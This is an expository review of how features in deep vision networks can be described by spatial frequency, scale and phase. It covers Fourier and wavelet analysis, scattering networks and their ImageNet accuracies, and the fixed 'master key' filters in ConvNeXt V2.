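# Describing high-level visual features of deep networks in frequency and scale terms

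## Spatial frequency, scale and what a description of a feature must do

A neural network for vision turns an image into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a large set of numbers from the previous layer's output. Researchers use the word "feature" for whatever in an image reliably raises one of these numbers or some combination of them. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes simple first-layer filters that look like Gabors, which are small striped patches that fade out towards their edges, and later layers that respond to parts of objects and eventually to fuller features such as faces. A few numbers (the width of the stripes, their orientation, the size of the patch) capture nearly everything about a Gabor. It is much less clear whether numbers of that kind can also describe the deeper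 features. The hard cases include texture, animacy (the distinction between living, self-moving things and other things) and objectness (the property of belonging to an object of any category, rather than to the background or another object).

### Gratings, amplitude and phase

The elementary pattern in this way of describing images is the grating, a set of stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. *Transform domain* (2025), a chapter of an online textbook on imaging systems, gives a formula for it that amounts to

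I(x, y) = M (1 + A sin(2π(ux + vy) + φ)).

M is the mean brightness, A is the contrast (between 0 and 1) and φ is the phase, which sets the position of the bright stripes. The numbers of repetitions along the horizontal and the vertical are u and v. They determine the orientation of the stripes and their spatial frequency, √(u² + v²), which is the number of times the light-dark pattern repeats over a given distance. Vision scientists usually measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle. A network has no viewing distance, so cycles per image is a more convenient unit. In an image 224 pixels wide, a grating of 28 cycles per image repeats every 8 pixels. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so 28 cycles per image is two octaves above 7.

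Any image is a sum of such gratings, and the Fourier transform finds them. For each frequency and orientation, it gives an amplitude (how strong the grating is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). Gratings that each span the whole image can add up to something small. *Transform domain* builds a single thin line, in an image 129 columns wide, from gratings of equal weight whose peaks all coincide at the centre. Everywhere else, the peaks of some gratings cancel the troughs of others. If the phases are randomised, the line turns into noise, even though the amplitudes are unchanged.

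Phase therefore carries most of the layout of a natural scene, as *Different symmetries, different mechanisms* notes in a study of symmetric patterns. The same study gives an exception relevant to texture, the perfectly regular repeating pattern, whose structure is in the amplitudes. In natural images, amplitude typically falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^α, with α between 0.5 and 1, so coarse structure accounts for most of the contrast in a photograph.

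### Wavelets, Gaussian derivatives and scale

A Fourier amplitude depends on brightness over the entire image, so it doesn't show where a pattern is. A strong component at 28 cycles per image could come from a striped shirt in one corner or from a fence along the whole width. Wavelets retain position. Each is a small oscillating filter with a definite position, orientation and scale, where scale means the size of the structure it responds to, in pixels or as a share of the image. A common example is the Gabor, a grating multiplied by a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve) so that only a few stripes remain. Simoncelli (2018), in *Review of Linear Systems Theory*, shows that its spectrum is a single Gaussian bump at the frequency of the grating. He also states that stretching a pattern by some factor compresses its spectrum by the same factor, so a Gabor of twice the size responds one octave lower.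 A Gabor locates a pattern but measures its frequency less precisely, since three stripes are too few to distinguish 28 cycles per image from 29.

Gaussian derivative filters also respond to a limited band of frequencies. Such a filter blurs the image with a Gaussian of width σ, which removes high frequencies, and then differentiates it along some direction, which suppresses low ones. The first derivative responds to edges, and the second to lines and bars. The n-th derivative's response to a grating of frequency f (in cycles per pixel) is proportional to fⁿ exp(−2π²σ²f²), which peaks at f = √n / (2πσ). With σ at 4 pixels in a 224-pixel image, the first derivative responds most strongly at about 9 cycles per image and the second at about 13. Halving σ doubles both frequencies.

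Scale in an image differs from the size of the thing depicted. Van Noord and Postma (2016), in *Learning scale-variant and scale-invariant features for deep image classification*, distinguish the resolution of an image (its number of pixels), the fineness of its detail, and the size of the objects in it. They point out that a filter covering a quarter of a portrait may take in a whole cheek, while one covering a sixteenth may take in only part of a nose. Spatial frequency likewise depends on whether it is measured relative to the image or to the object. Suppose an object fills 112 pixels, half the width of a 224-pixel image. A pattern of 28 cycles per image repeats every 8 pixels, so it has 14 cycles per object. If the object shrinks to a quarter of the image's width and its markings shrink with it, the markings still have 14 cycles per object but now have 56 per image. The choice of unit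 matters a good deal, for instance when a study asks which band of frequencies people need to recognise something.

### Units, feature maps and the limits of a grid

In a convolutional network, a layer slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, over the input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. A nonlinear step follows, most often rectification, which replaces negative results with zero. The values that one filter gives over all positions form a feature map, or channel. "Unit" can mean the whole channel or a single neuron in it, which is one filter at one position. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network trained for image classification* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair) gives the dimensions of AlexNet, an early and much-studied network. Its first layer has 96 kernels of 11 by 11 pixels, each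 repeated over a 55 by 55 grid of positions. The whole network has more than 1.5 million units, but only 22,096 are distinct because the rest are shifted copies.

Deeper units draw on larger regions of the image, and the grids shrink because the network computes values only at every second or fourth position or pools neighbours together. A vision transformer coarsens the image in a single step by cutting it into squares, often 16 pixels on a side, and representing each as a vector called a patch token. Later layers update each token by mixing in information from other tokens. The values of one vector entry across all the squares again form a feature map.

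A grid needs at least two points per cycle to represent a grating. This bound, the Nyquist limit, applies to feature maps as well as images.

| Grid | Points across | Most cycles across the grid | Shortest period in the input image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image, 224 pixels wide | 224 | 112 | 2 pixels |
| AlexNet, first convolutional layer | 55 | 27.5 | 8 pixels |
| Transformer with 16-pixel patches | 14 | 7 | 32 pixels |
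| AlexNet, last pooling layer | 6 | 3 | 64 pixels |

These limits apply along the horizontal and vertical axes. A diagonal grating can reach a frequency √2 times as high, or about 158 cycles in the 224-pixel image. A transformer's feature map can hold at most 7 cycles per image along either axis, which corresponds to alternation between one 16-pixel square and the next and is coarse compared with what the image itself can hold.

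### Three things that go by the name of spectrum

Much confusion in this literature comes from using the same word for the frequency content of an input image, of a filter's weights and of a feature map.

The 112-cycle limit applies to the spectrum of the input image. Studies that remove a band of frequencies from photographs operate on this spectrum. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) also uses it, measuring how strongly small changes at each input frequency would alter a network's error. The method takes the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, Fourier-transforms it, and adds up the power in rings of equal frequency. The measured sensitivity varied with the training data, the training method and the architecture. It describes how a network depends on its input, but not what any one unit represents.

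A filter's weights have a spectrum too. Pospisil et al. observe that many of AlexNet's first-layer kernels respond only within a limited band of frequencies and orientations. However, these kernels are only 11 pixels wide. One cycle across 11 pixels corresponds to about 21 cycles across AlexNet's 227-pixel input, so the weights cannot distinguish finely among frequencies below that. From the second layer onward, the weights multiply feature maps instead of pixels, so their spectrum refers to the preceding layer's grid and does not directly give image frequencies.

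The feature-map spectrum describes how quickly a unit's values change across its own grid. (Graph frequency, a related notion for transformers, uses similarity between tokens instead of distance on the grid.) The feature-map spectrum can differ completely from the image's spectrum. If a fine weave at 90 cycles per image fills a picture, a unit that responds to the weave has the same high value everywhere, so its map contains only frequency zero. If the weave covers only the left half, the map is uniform within each half but has a sharp step at the border, and the higher frequencies this step adds are due to the edge of the region rather than the fineness of the weave.

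Coarse sampling also causes aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the grid appears as a lower-frequency one. The first step of a vision transformer applies the same weights to each square patch, at 14 positions across the image. A grating of 17 cycles per image advances by 17/14 of a cycle from one patch to the next, which on the grid is indistinguishable from 3/14 of a cycle, so the feature map shows 3 cycles. A peak in a feature map's spectrum is therefore not evidence that the image contained that frequency.

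### Where frequency description is complete

There is one class of systems for which gratings tell the whole story. A system is linear if its response to a weighted sum of inputs is the same weighted sum of its responses to each. It is shift-invariant if moving the input merely moves the output. Simoncelli's proof that gratings suffice for such a system takes only a few lines. Write the filter's weights as r(m) and the input, in one dimension, as x(n). The output is

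y(n) = Σ r(m) x(n − m), summed over m.

Put in a sinusoid, x(n) = cos(ωn). Since cos(ω(n − m)) = cos(ωn) cos(ωm) + sin(ωn) sin(ωm), the output becomes c·cos(ωn) + s·sin(ωn), where c is the sum of r(m) cos(ωm) and s the sum of r(m) sin(ωm). Neither depends on position. A cosine plus a sine of the same frequency is just one shifted sinusoid, so

y(n) = A cos(ωn − φ), with A = √(c² + s²) and tan φ = s/c.

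The filter changes a sinusoid's amplitude and phase but not its frequency. Because every image is a sum of sinusoids, and the response to a sum is the sum of the responses, a table of A and φ for each frequency predicts the output for every possible image. The first convolution of a network nearly behaves this way, except at the borders of the image. If its stride is greater than one, it is also shift-invariant only for shifts by multiples of the stride.

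This result helps settle an old dispute about the brain. In the 1960s Hubel and Wiesel recorded cells in visual cortex that responded to bars and edges at particular orientations, and many took these cells to be feature detectors. In 1968 Campbell and Robson applied Fourier analysis to the visibility of gratings, and their work inspired a rival account in which the visual system splits the image into frequency bands. Maffei and Fiorentini (1973) stated this claim in the title of their paper, *The visual cortex as a spatial frequency analyser*. In *Adaptation to a spatial impulse*, however, Legge (1976) judged the support for the Fourier model suggestive but strictly qualitative.

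De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982) provided better data in *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*, measuring spatial tuning in 358 cells. Many cells were tuned to narrow frequency bands, and cells responding to the same part of the visual field covered a wide range of preferred frequencies. They suggested treating the cells as two-dimensional spatial filters, selective for both frequency and orientation. Ginsburg, in *Spatial Filtering and Mechanisms of Perception*, had argued that the bar-detector and frequency-filter accounts described the same thing, since a filter with a bar-shaped profile is a bar detector in space and a band-pass filter in frequency. Theorists also replaced the Fourier transform over the whole visual field with local functions such as Gabors and wavelets, as *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation in vision, illusion, and cognition*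 recounts.

Ginsburg's equivalence holds for linear filters, but the cortex is only partly linear. De Valois and colleagues showed cells a grating that flickered in place, with its light and dark bars swapping positions. Simple cells, as Hubel and Wiesel had named them, hardly fired when the grating was placed so that one half of the cell's central region gained as much light as the other half lost. Linear summation predicts this, although the output was still rectified, since a cell cannot fire fewer than zero times a second. Complex cells had no such null position and responded at twice the flicker rate, which no linear filter can do. This distinction is also useful for networks. A first-layer unit resembles a simple cell in that it sums its inputs linearly and then rectifies the result, and frequency describes it well. Deeper units take rectified signals as their input.

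### What a nonlinearity does to frequency

Rectification creates frequencies that the input lacked. Setting the negative half of a cosine to zero leaves a constant of 1/π, the original frequency at half its amplitude, and components at every even multiple of that frequency. More seriously, the response to a sum of gratings is no longer the sum of the responses to each one, so responses to single gratings cannot predict the output for a photograph.

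A grating with varying contrast makes the consequence concrete. Let x run from 0 to 1 across the image, and let a carrier of 40 cycles have a contrast that swells and fades 4 times, to a depth m between 0 and 1:

s(x) = (1 + m cos(2π·4x)) cos(2π·40x).

A viewer sees fine stripes grouped into four broad bands. The product of two cosines equals half the cosine of their difference plus half the cosine of their sum, which gives

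s(x) = cos(2π·40x) + (m/2) cos(2π·36x) + (m/2) cos(2π·44x).

The spectrum has components at 36, 40 and 44 cycles but none at 4, because the average brightness is the same inside the bands and between them. A linear filter for 4 cycles per image therefore gives no response. Squaring the signal makes its components interact. The components at 36 and 44 each differ from the one at 40 by 4 cycles, and each of these two pairs contributes a 4-cycle term of amplitude m/2, for a total of m. Rectification also produces a 4-cycle term, with amplitude m/π.

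Whether this happens depends on phase, which a list of amplitudes leaves out. Reversing the sign of only the 36-cycle component leaves the amplitudes at 36, 40 and 44 cycles unchanged. After squaring, though, the two contributions at 4 cycles have opposite signs and cancel, so the only slow variation left is a weaker one at 8 cycles. Averaging a linear filter's squared output over the whole image gives the same value for both patterns. A second filter that measures how the squared output varies from place to place distinguishes them.

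Human vision responds to such contrast patterns. In *Behavioral signatures of Y-like neuronal responses in human vision*, Ramirez, Thompson and colleagues (2022) had six people judge which way a slow contrast envelope drifted across a finer carrier. The carrier's flicker rate made no significant difference, whereas faster flicker impaired motion judgements with ordinary gratings. They take this as a sign of separate, nonlinear processing. In the usual model, fine filters respond to the carrier, rectification turns its local contrast into a positive signal, and a coarser filter responds to variation in that signal. *Encoding and estimation of first- and second-order binocular disparity in natural images* cites neurons in cats and monkeys that fit this model and respond to differences in both brightness and contrast. In the brain imaging data of *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses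 in Human Visual Cortex*, the nonlinearity that makes responses depend on variation in contrast was much stronger in the second and third visual areas than in the first, but in the fourth it fell back to about the level of the first.

The first two layers of most convolutional networks also convolve, rectify and convolve again. A second-layer unit that responds to the four bands has no single frequency, so an adequate description must include the carrier, the envelope, the orientation of each and the nonlinear step that connects them. If the unit also responds to plain 4-cycle gratings, an experimenter who tests it with only plain gratings will record a preference for 4 cycles and miss its response to the four bands.

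### Three tests of a description

A description of a unit, in frequency terms or others, should be fitted on some images and then predict the unit's response to new ones. Pospisil and colleagues fitted AlexNet's units with a model that doesn't use frequency, only the curvature of an object's outline and the angular position of that curvature around the object's centre. For one second-layer unit, the model's output correlated at 0.78 with the responses to 362 simple shapes, a good fit that shuffling the responses destroyed. The shapes were white silhouettes on black, and success on photographs would be a much stronger result. But many properties vary together in natural images, so a description can predict responses well by naming a property that merely varies with what drives the unit.

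Matching closes part of that gap. The experimenter builds images that agree on everything the description mentions but differ otherwise, and checks whether the unit responds equally to them. If it does not, the description has left something out. The two patterns with components at 36, 40 and 44 cycles are a small example of this test, and a description in terms of amplitudes fails it for any unit that responds to the envelope. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) used recordings from the second visual area, V2, of responses to textures and to noise with a matching spectrum. A subset of 103 second-layer units in a convolutional network reproduced the V2 data well. No set of first-layer units did, even when the selection could draw on all of them, so the network's first layer does not supply whatever separates a texture from its matched noise in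 V2.

A description can also be tested by intervention, which means changing the described quantity, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the feature changes as the description implies. If a unit is said to respond most strongly to 28 cycles per image, moving the pattern to 56 should weaken the response by a predictable amount. Holding the rest fixed is difficult, because shrinking a picture to raise its frequencies also shrinks the objects in it. Removing a frequency band also lowers the overall contrast, especially if the band is low, because natural images have most of their contrast at low frequencies. *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images* (Perfetto, Wilder and Walther, 2020) found that simple decisions about how to filter and display the images could produce drastically different results in people, and that equalising contrast across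 the filtered versions was critical to a sound conclusion. A network that fails on low-pass images may likewise be failing because of low contrast, or because its training didn't include that kind of blur, and the experimenter has to rule out both before attributing the failure to the missing frequencies.

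## Networks built from fixed wavelets and Gaussian derivatives

Researchers can test whether a network needs to learn its spatial filters by fixing them before training. A formula sets every filter's shape, scale and orientation, and training adjusts only the remaining weights. If the network classifies photographs about as well as an ordinary one, learned spatial filters were not necessary for that accuracy. In tests with wavelets and with Gaussian derivatives, networks with fixed filters come close to the accuracy of networks with learned filters, provided that they can still learn how to combine the filters' outputs.

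### The scattering transform

The scattering transform, which Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012, is a convolutional network with no learned weights at all. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, describe the version for images. It begins with a single complex wavelet ψ whose average is zero. A complex wavelet amounts to two real ones of the same scale and orientation, with stripes a quarter of a cycle apart. Stretching ψ by a factor of 2^j and rotating it by an angle θ produces a whole family,

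ψ_{j,θ}(u) = 2^(−2j) ψ(2^(−j) r_{−θ} u),

where u is a position in the image and r_{−θ} a rotation. Each increase of j by one lowers the preferred frequency by an octave.

The first step convolves the image x with one of these wavelets. At every position the result is a complex number a + ib. Its size gives the local strength of the pattern, and its angle, the phase, gives the point in the light-dark cycle at which the position lies. Averaging these numbers over a region would yield almost nothing, because they oscillate around zero and cancel. The second step therefore takes the modulus, √(a² + b²), which keeps the strength and drops the phase. The third step blurs the modulus with a Gaussian φ_J about 2^J pixels wide and keeps one value every 2^J pixels. Together they give the first-order coefficients:

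S₁x(u; j, θ) = |x ∗ ψ_{j,θ}| ∗ φ_J (2^J u).

Each of these measures how much contrast a neighbourhood has in one band of frequencies and orientations. The blur has erased any variation in that contrast finer than 2^J pixels. To get it back, the transform applies a second wavelet to the modulus before blurring, and takes the modulus again:

S₂x(u; j, θ, j′, θ′) = ||x ∗ ψ_{j,θ}| ∗ ψ_{j′,θ′}| ∗ φ_J (2^J u), with j′ > j.

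The second wavelet is always larger than the first, because the modulus varies more slowly than the oscillation that produced it and a finer wavelet would respond only weakly to it. Second-order coefficients respond to patterns of contrast, such as a fine grating whose contrast rises and falls across the image.

Nothing forces the procedure to stop at two. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, write it for any order. Let λ stand for a scale and an orientation together, and let a path p = (λ₁, …, λ_q) list the wavelets in the order of their use. Then U[∅]x = x,

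U[p]x = |U[(λ₁, …, λ_{q−1})]x ∗ ψ_{λ_q}|,

and the coefficient is U[p]x ∗ φ_J. They also give the final average a statistical reading. If an image is a sample from a random process with the same statistics everywhere, as an idealised texture is, the average over a window is an unbiased estimate of the expected value of U[p]x for that process.

The scales and orientations of the wavelets thus fully describe what each coefficient measures. Suppose the wavelets come in four scales, tuned to 80, 40, 20 and 10 cycles per image. A second-order coefficient might combine a 40-cycle wavelet for vertical stripes with a 10-cycle wavelet for horizontal ones. It measures how strongly the contrast of fine vertical stripes varies from top to bottom, at about ten cycles per image height. The transform has fairly few channels. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020)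 gives the number as 1 + JL + J(J − 1)L²/2 for a second-order transform with J scales and L orientations. Four scales and eight orientations make 1 + 32 + 384 = 417 channels, or 1,251 for the three colour channels of a photograph. A 224-pixel image has these values at each of 14 by 14 positions.

### Accuracy on photographs

The usual test is ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of validation images for which the network ranks the correct category first. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues obtained 26.1% from scattering coefficients with a linear classifier, which scores each category by a weighted sum of the coefficients. That is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing but less than half of AlexNet's 56.5%.

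The gap comes from the form in which scattering coefficients represent the information, not from lost information, since the image can be reconstructed from them. A linear classifier on these coefficients does well on handwritten digits and textures, where members of a category differ mainly by small shifts and deformations. It does less well on photographs of dog breeds, where images of one breed also differ in pose, lighting and background.

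Zarka and colleagues then added one learned component, a dictionary. The version of scattering they used has 1,539 channels, because it keeps four separate phases at first order. A learned linear step first reduces these to a vector β of 256 numbers at each position. The network then looks for a code α, with no negative entries, that makes

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ α(m)

as small as possible. D is the dictionary, a matrix with 2,048 columns, and each column is a particular mixture of the 256 numbers. The first term asks the chosen columns to add up to β, and the second penalises using many of them. Training adjusts D together with the classifier, so columns that help to tell categories apart survive. The resulting codes had only about 4% non-zero entries, and the mixtures they selected left out roughly half the energy of β, which the authors interpret as clutter. Accuracy with a linear classifier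 rose from 26.1% to 51.6%.

With a larger classifier that has two hidden layers, like AlexNet's, accuracy was 42.0% without the dictionary and 59.2% with it, the latter higher than AlexNet's. They also tried using a second, learned matrix in the search for α where the mathematics calls for D itself. This raised accuracy to 62.8%, but the output no longer came close to minimising the expression above, and they regarded this version as not mathematically understood. Zhang and colleagues use the term "algorithmic alignment gap" for the general problem that a network whose architecture comes from an explicit algorithm may not implement that algorithm after training. For texture classification, they address it by starting a network with weights that compute a scattering transform exactly, then limiting how far fine-tuning can move them.

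The dictionary is applied after all the wavelet stages. Zarka, Guth and Mallat moved the learning between the stages, using 1 × 1 convolutions. A 1 × 1 convolution replaces the channel values at each position with learned weighted sums of those values, using the same weights at every position. It has no spatial extent, so it cannot blur or detect edges, but it determines how channels are combined before the next wavelet is applied. With this mixing at every stage and a linear classifier at the end, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 57.7%. Adding a learned thresholding step, which sets small values to zero and so reduces the variation within categories, raised it to 70.3%, compared with 69.8% for ResNet-18, an ordinary network with learned filters throughout.

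In Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, the same group dropped the thresholds and every bias term. Each layer of their network computes

x_{j+1} = |W P_j x_j|,

where P_j is the learned mixing, W the fixed wavelet filtering, and the modulus the only nonlinearity. This reached 64.1%. A variant that hands on the wavelet outputs both with and without the modulus reached 69.9%.

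| Network | What training adjusts | Top-1 accuracy, ImageNet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, linear classifier | Classifier | 26.1% | Zarka, Thiry and colleagues |
| Scattering, classifier with two hidden layers | Classifier | 42.0% | Zarka, Thiry and colleagues |
| Scattering and dictionary, linear classifier | Channel reduction, dictionary, classifier | 51.6% | Zarka, Thiry and colleagues |
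| AlexNet | Everything | 56.5% | Zarka, Thiry and colleagues |
| Scattering with mixing at every stage | Mixing, classifier | 57.7% | Zarka, Guth and Mallat |
| Scattering and dictionary, classifier with two hidden layers | Channel reduction, dictionary, classifier | 59.2% | Zarka, Thiry and colleagues |
| Mixing and modulus | Mixing, classifier | 64.1% | Guth and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | Everything | 69.8% | Guth and colleagues |
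| Mixing and modulus, phase also handed on | Mixing, classifier | 69.9% | Guth and colleagues |
| Scattering with mixing and thresholding at every stage | Mixing, thresholding frames, classifier | 70.3% | Zarka, Guth and Mallat |

None of the wavelet networks in the table has learned spatial filters in its wavelet stages, yet their accuracy ranges from 26% to 70%. Some of the rise may come from depth, since the versions with mixing at every stage have more layers than the plain transform, but most of it must come from the mixing. Where the mixing happens also matters, because adding two hidden layers at the end raises scattering's accuracy to only 42.0%.

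The comparison is limited because ResNet-18 is a small member of its family and was already several years old. On the easier top-5 measure, which counts a success if the right category is among five guesses, the best network of Guth and colleagues had 89.0%, and ResNet-152 has 94.1%. Zarka, Guth and Mallat note that their arrangement with fixed wavelets increases the number of learned parameters, because the mixing acts on the larger set of channels that the wavelets produce.

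### What removing phase contributes

The modulus is the one nonlinear step in the scattering transform, and it works by throwing phase away. This looks odd at first, given that phase carries most of the layout of a scene. The reason lies in what happens when an image moves. Shifting an image by τ pixels multiplies its Fourier coefficient at frequency ω by exp(−iωτ), which changes the phase and leaves the amplitude alone. Guth and colleagues prove that nearly the same holds for a wavelet. If ψ has centre frequency ξ and bandwidth σ (both in radians per pixel), and x_τ is the shifted image, then at every position

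|x_τ ∗ ψ − exp(−iξτ)(x ∗ ψ)| ≤ σ |τ| ‖x‖.

Shifting the image by much less than 1/σ changes only the phase of the response. If the stripes repeat every 8 pixels, a 2-pixel shift changes the phase by a quarter of a cycle, and a 4-pixel shift reverses the sign of the response.

Shifting a photograph by a few pixels usually doesn't change what it shows. Within any category, therefore, the phases at fine scales take all values about equally often, and the average of x ∗ ψ is zero. A linear classifier needs categories to have different averages, so it can use only overall colour. Taking the modulus removes the phase and leaves a positive quantity whose average can differ between categories such as zebras and horses. The modulus of the Fourier transform is also unaffected by shifts, but it changes a great deal under slight deformations of the image. Wavelets tolerate these deformations better because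 they cover a small region and a wider frequency band.

A small experiment by Zarka, Guth and Mallat supports this. They put a single layer of learned filters in front of a linear classifier and compared two nonlinear steps. The absolute value removes the sign of each response, which is the real-number equivalent of phase. Soft thresholding shrinks each response towards zero but keeps its sign. On handwritten digits, which are always centred in the image, the two were about equally good, with errors of 1.3% and 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs whose subjects vary in position, the absolute value did better, with an error of 28.1% compared with 34.8% for thresholding.

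Ordinary networks have no complex numbers and no modulus, but they can get the same result with rectification. Let ψ_α be the real filter that one obtains from ψ by shifting its stripes by a phase α. Then, as Guth and colleagues show,

|x ∗ ψ| = ½ ∫ max(0, x ∗ ψ_α) dα, with α running from −π to π.

Replacing the integral with a sum over four phases gives a rough approximation. If the response has modulus r and phase φ, the four rectified outputs add up to r(|cos φ| + |sin φ|), which after rescaling lies between 79% and 111% of r. The first layers of trained networks contain groups of filters with nearly the same orientation and frequency but shifted stripes, as this computation requires.

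Guth and colleagues go further and argue that the nonlinear steps of a classifier mainly serve to remove phase. Accuracy dropped considerably when they replaced the modulus with thresholding that preserves phase, and in a summary of the work they call phase collapse both sufficient and necessary for the accuracy of ResNet-18. The claim that it is necessary rests on the alternatives they tried and a theoretical argument. Phase collapse is sufficient as the nonlinearity of a network that also learns its mixing, but not by itself, since the plain scattering transform collapses phase at every step and gets only about 27% accuracy.

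Their best result also depended on keeping some phase. Passing on the wavelet outputs without the modulus, as well as those with it, added nearly six points. They explain that position is arbitrary at fine scales but often not at coarse ones, where phase records where things are (the sky, for example, is at the top). *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) adds that scrambling the signs of wavelet coefficients destroys the geometric structure of an image. A list of strengths by scale and orientation is therefore an incomplete description even of these networks, because shapes also differ in how their phases line up across positions and frequencies.

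### Eight filters for a modern network

Scattering networks start from theory and add learning. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) instead start from trained filters and ask whether those filters already follow a theory. They study ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern convolutional network that performs on a par with transformers. Its blocks separate spatial filtering from channel mixing, which older convolutional layers do together. A depthwise convolution first applies one 7 × 7 filter to each channel, and then two 1 × 1 convolutions, with a nonlinear step between them, mix the channels.

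Babaiee and others had earlier clustered millions of depthwise filters from trained networks and found a few recurring shapes, much the same at all depths and across architectures and training sets. To find the smallest useful set, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each 7 by 7 filter to a single number. They decoded a range of these numbers into candidate filters. They replaced each filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its nearest candidate, then removed candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy held steady down to eight candidates, the "master key filters", and dropped with fewer.

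Most of them look like simple derivatives. Four measure the difference between neighbouring points in one of the four directions along the axes, each sitting about half a grid step off centre. Two more are centred horizontal and vertical derivatives at a somewhat larger scale. The seventh sharpens the map, and the eighth is a plain Gaussian blur. Lindeberg and colleagues modelled them with a version of the Gaussian designed for grids, T(m, n; σ), followed by small difference operators. The horizontal derivative, for example, is

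h(m, n) = ½ [T(m + 1, n; σ) − T(m − 1, n; σ)],

with separate values of σ for the two axes. They tried several ways of choosing σ. The most successful matched the spatial spread of the model filter to that of the learned one, weighting the centre more heavily so that stray values at the rim would not inflate the estimate. All the scales came out very fine, about 0.5 to 1.1 grid steps.

The models match the filters closely but not exactly. One of the four off-centre filters responds to a gradient in the wrong direction nearly 30% as strongly as to one in the right direction, whereas a true derivative would give zero. An experiment was needed to determine whether such differences matter.

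The first test replaced all 6,624 depthwise filters of the trained network with their nearest model filters and changed nothing else. ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.79% to 65.70%. The other ways of choosing σ gave between 60.97% and 63.96%. Each model filter was fitted with a multiplier and a constant offset. The offset matters because adding a constant to all 49 weights of a filter adds a multiple of the local average to its output, so in effect every filter could also include a broad, flat blur.

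In the second test, they froze the eight model filters and trained everything else for 300 epochs (passes through the training set). The averages over three runs were as follows.

| Depthwise filters | Top-1 accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Learned freely | 82.794% |
| The eight master key filters, frozen | 82.695% |
| The eight fitted models, frozen | 82.545% |
| The eight fitted models, with trainable scales | 82.609% |

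The network with fixed filters and the freely trained network differed by a quarter of a percentage point. This is a much stronger result than the scattering networks achieved, in a much better network, but the experiment favored the fixed filters in two ways. Lindeberg and colleagues chose which of the eight filters each channel should get by finding the closest match in a fully trained network. The remaining weights came from pretraining, in which the network learned to fill in hidden parts of images while its spatial filters were free to change. The freely trained network had the same pretrained start, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether eight formulas and a random start would have been enough. None of the four configurations assigns filters to channels at random, which would have shown how much the assignment contributes. The experiment also replaced only the depthwise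 filters, leaving learned spatial convolutions in the stem and in the steps that shrink the grid between stages.

### Why the mixing carries the content

Most of the weights in a ConvNeXt block are used to mix channels. In a block with 768 channels, the spatial filters have 49 × 768 = 37,632 weights. The two 1 × 1 convolutions that mix the channels, first expanding them fourfold to 3,072 and then reducing them back to 768, have 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the spatial filters hold 0.79% of the block's weights. Their share is about 6% in the early blocks with 96 channels, and 1.2% across all blocks of the Tiny model.

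The drop to 65.70% after substitution shows that a small share of the weights can matter a lot. The retrained networks show that the mixing weights can adapt to generic filters and recover almost all of the loss. There is no similar evidence that good filters can make up for a lack of learned mixing. In the scattering experiments, networks with good filters but no learned mixing stayed at about 27%.

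The spatial filters also hold little information. Choosing one of eight filters takes at most three bits per channel, or under 20,000 bits for the whole network, which has some 26 million mixing weights. The choices are also uneven. After training with adjustable scales, 4,176 of the 6,624 filters (63%) were plain blurs, and only 23% were derivatives of any kind. If the same few filters recur at every depth and for every training set, they cannot explain why one channel responds to fur and another to wheels.

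It would be a mistake, then, to conclude from eight generic filters that the network has eight generic kinds of feature. A filter's shape describes what it does to its input, and in a deep layer its input is a feature map. For purely linear layers this would hardly matter. If a map is g ∗ x, the image x convolved with some filter g, then its derivative is

∂(g ∗ x) = (∂g) ∗ x,

so the derivative of the map is simply the image's response to another filter, ∂g, which has a scale and an orientation of its own. Rectification breaks this. The derivative of max(0, g ∗ x) equals (∂g) ∗ x where the response is positive and zero elsewhere, and which places those are depends on the image. After several layers no single filter on the image has the same effect. If a deep map is high wherever there is fur, its horizontal derivative is large at the left and right borders of the furry region, whatever the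 brightness does there. The operation is still a derivative, but the feature is something like "fur ends here".

The meaning of a filter's scale changes with depth in the same way. For a 224-pixel image, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's feature maps are 56 grid points wide in the first stage and 7 in the last. The fitted horizontal derivative, with σ of about 1.1 grid steps, responds best to variation of roughly 7 cycles across the map in the first stage and 1 cycle in the last. These frequencies describe variation in the feature maps, not in the photograph.

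Lindeberg and colleagues add a caution that supports the same conclusion. In principle, horizontal and vertical derivatives of the same map can be combined into a derivative in any direction φ, which is cos φ times the horizontal one plus sin φ times the vertical one. But a depthwise layer applies its filters to different channels, which generally hold different maps. Lindeberg and colleagues therefore offer this reading for the population of filters as a whole, not for any single unit.

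Scattering coefficients avoid these difficulties because each is computed along a single path. The second wavelet also acts on a rectified signal, but that signal comes from one known scale and orientation, so the scales and orientations along the path still describe the coefficient exactly. This is no longer true when learned weights mix the channels. In the network of Guth and colleagues, the input to each deeper wavelet is a weighted sum of all the channels of the previous layer. Even after one such step, a channel cannot be described as a weighted list of paths, because |W(a z₁ + b z₂)| is not a|W z₁| + b|W z₂|. Two channels can reinforce each other at one position and cancel at the next, depending on the image. Every wavelet in the network still has a known scale and orientation, but these no longer specify what a deep channel responds to, so finding out requires showing it images.

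## What single units respond to when tested with gratings and shapes

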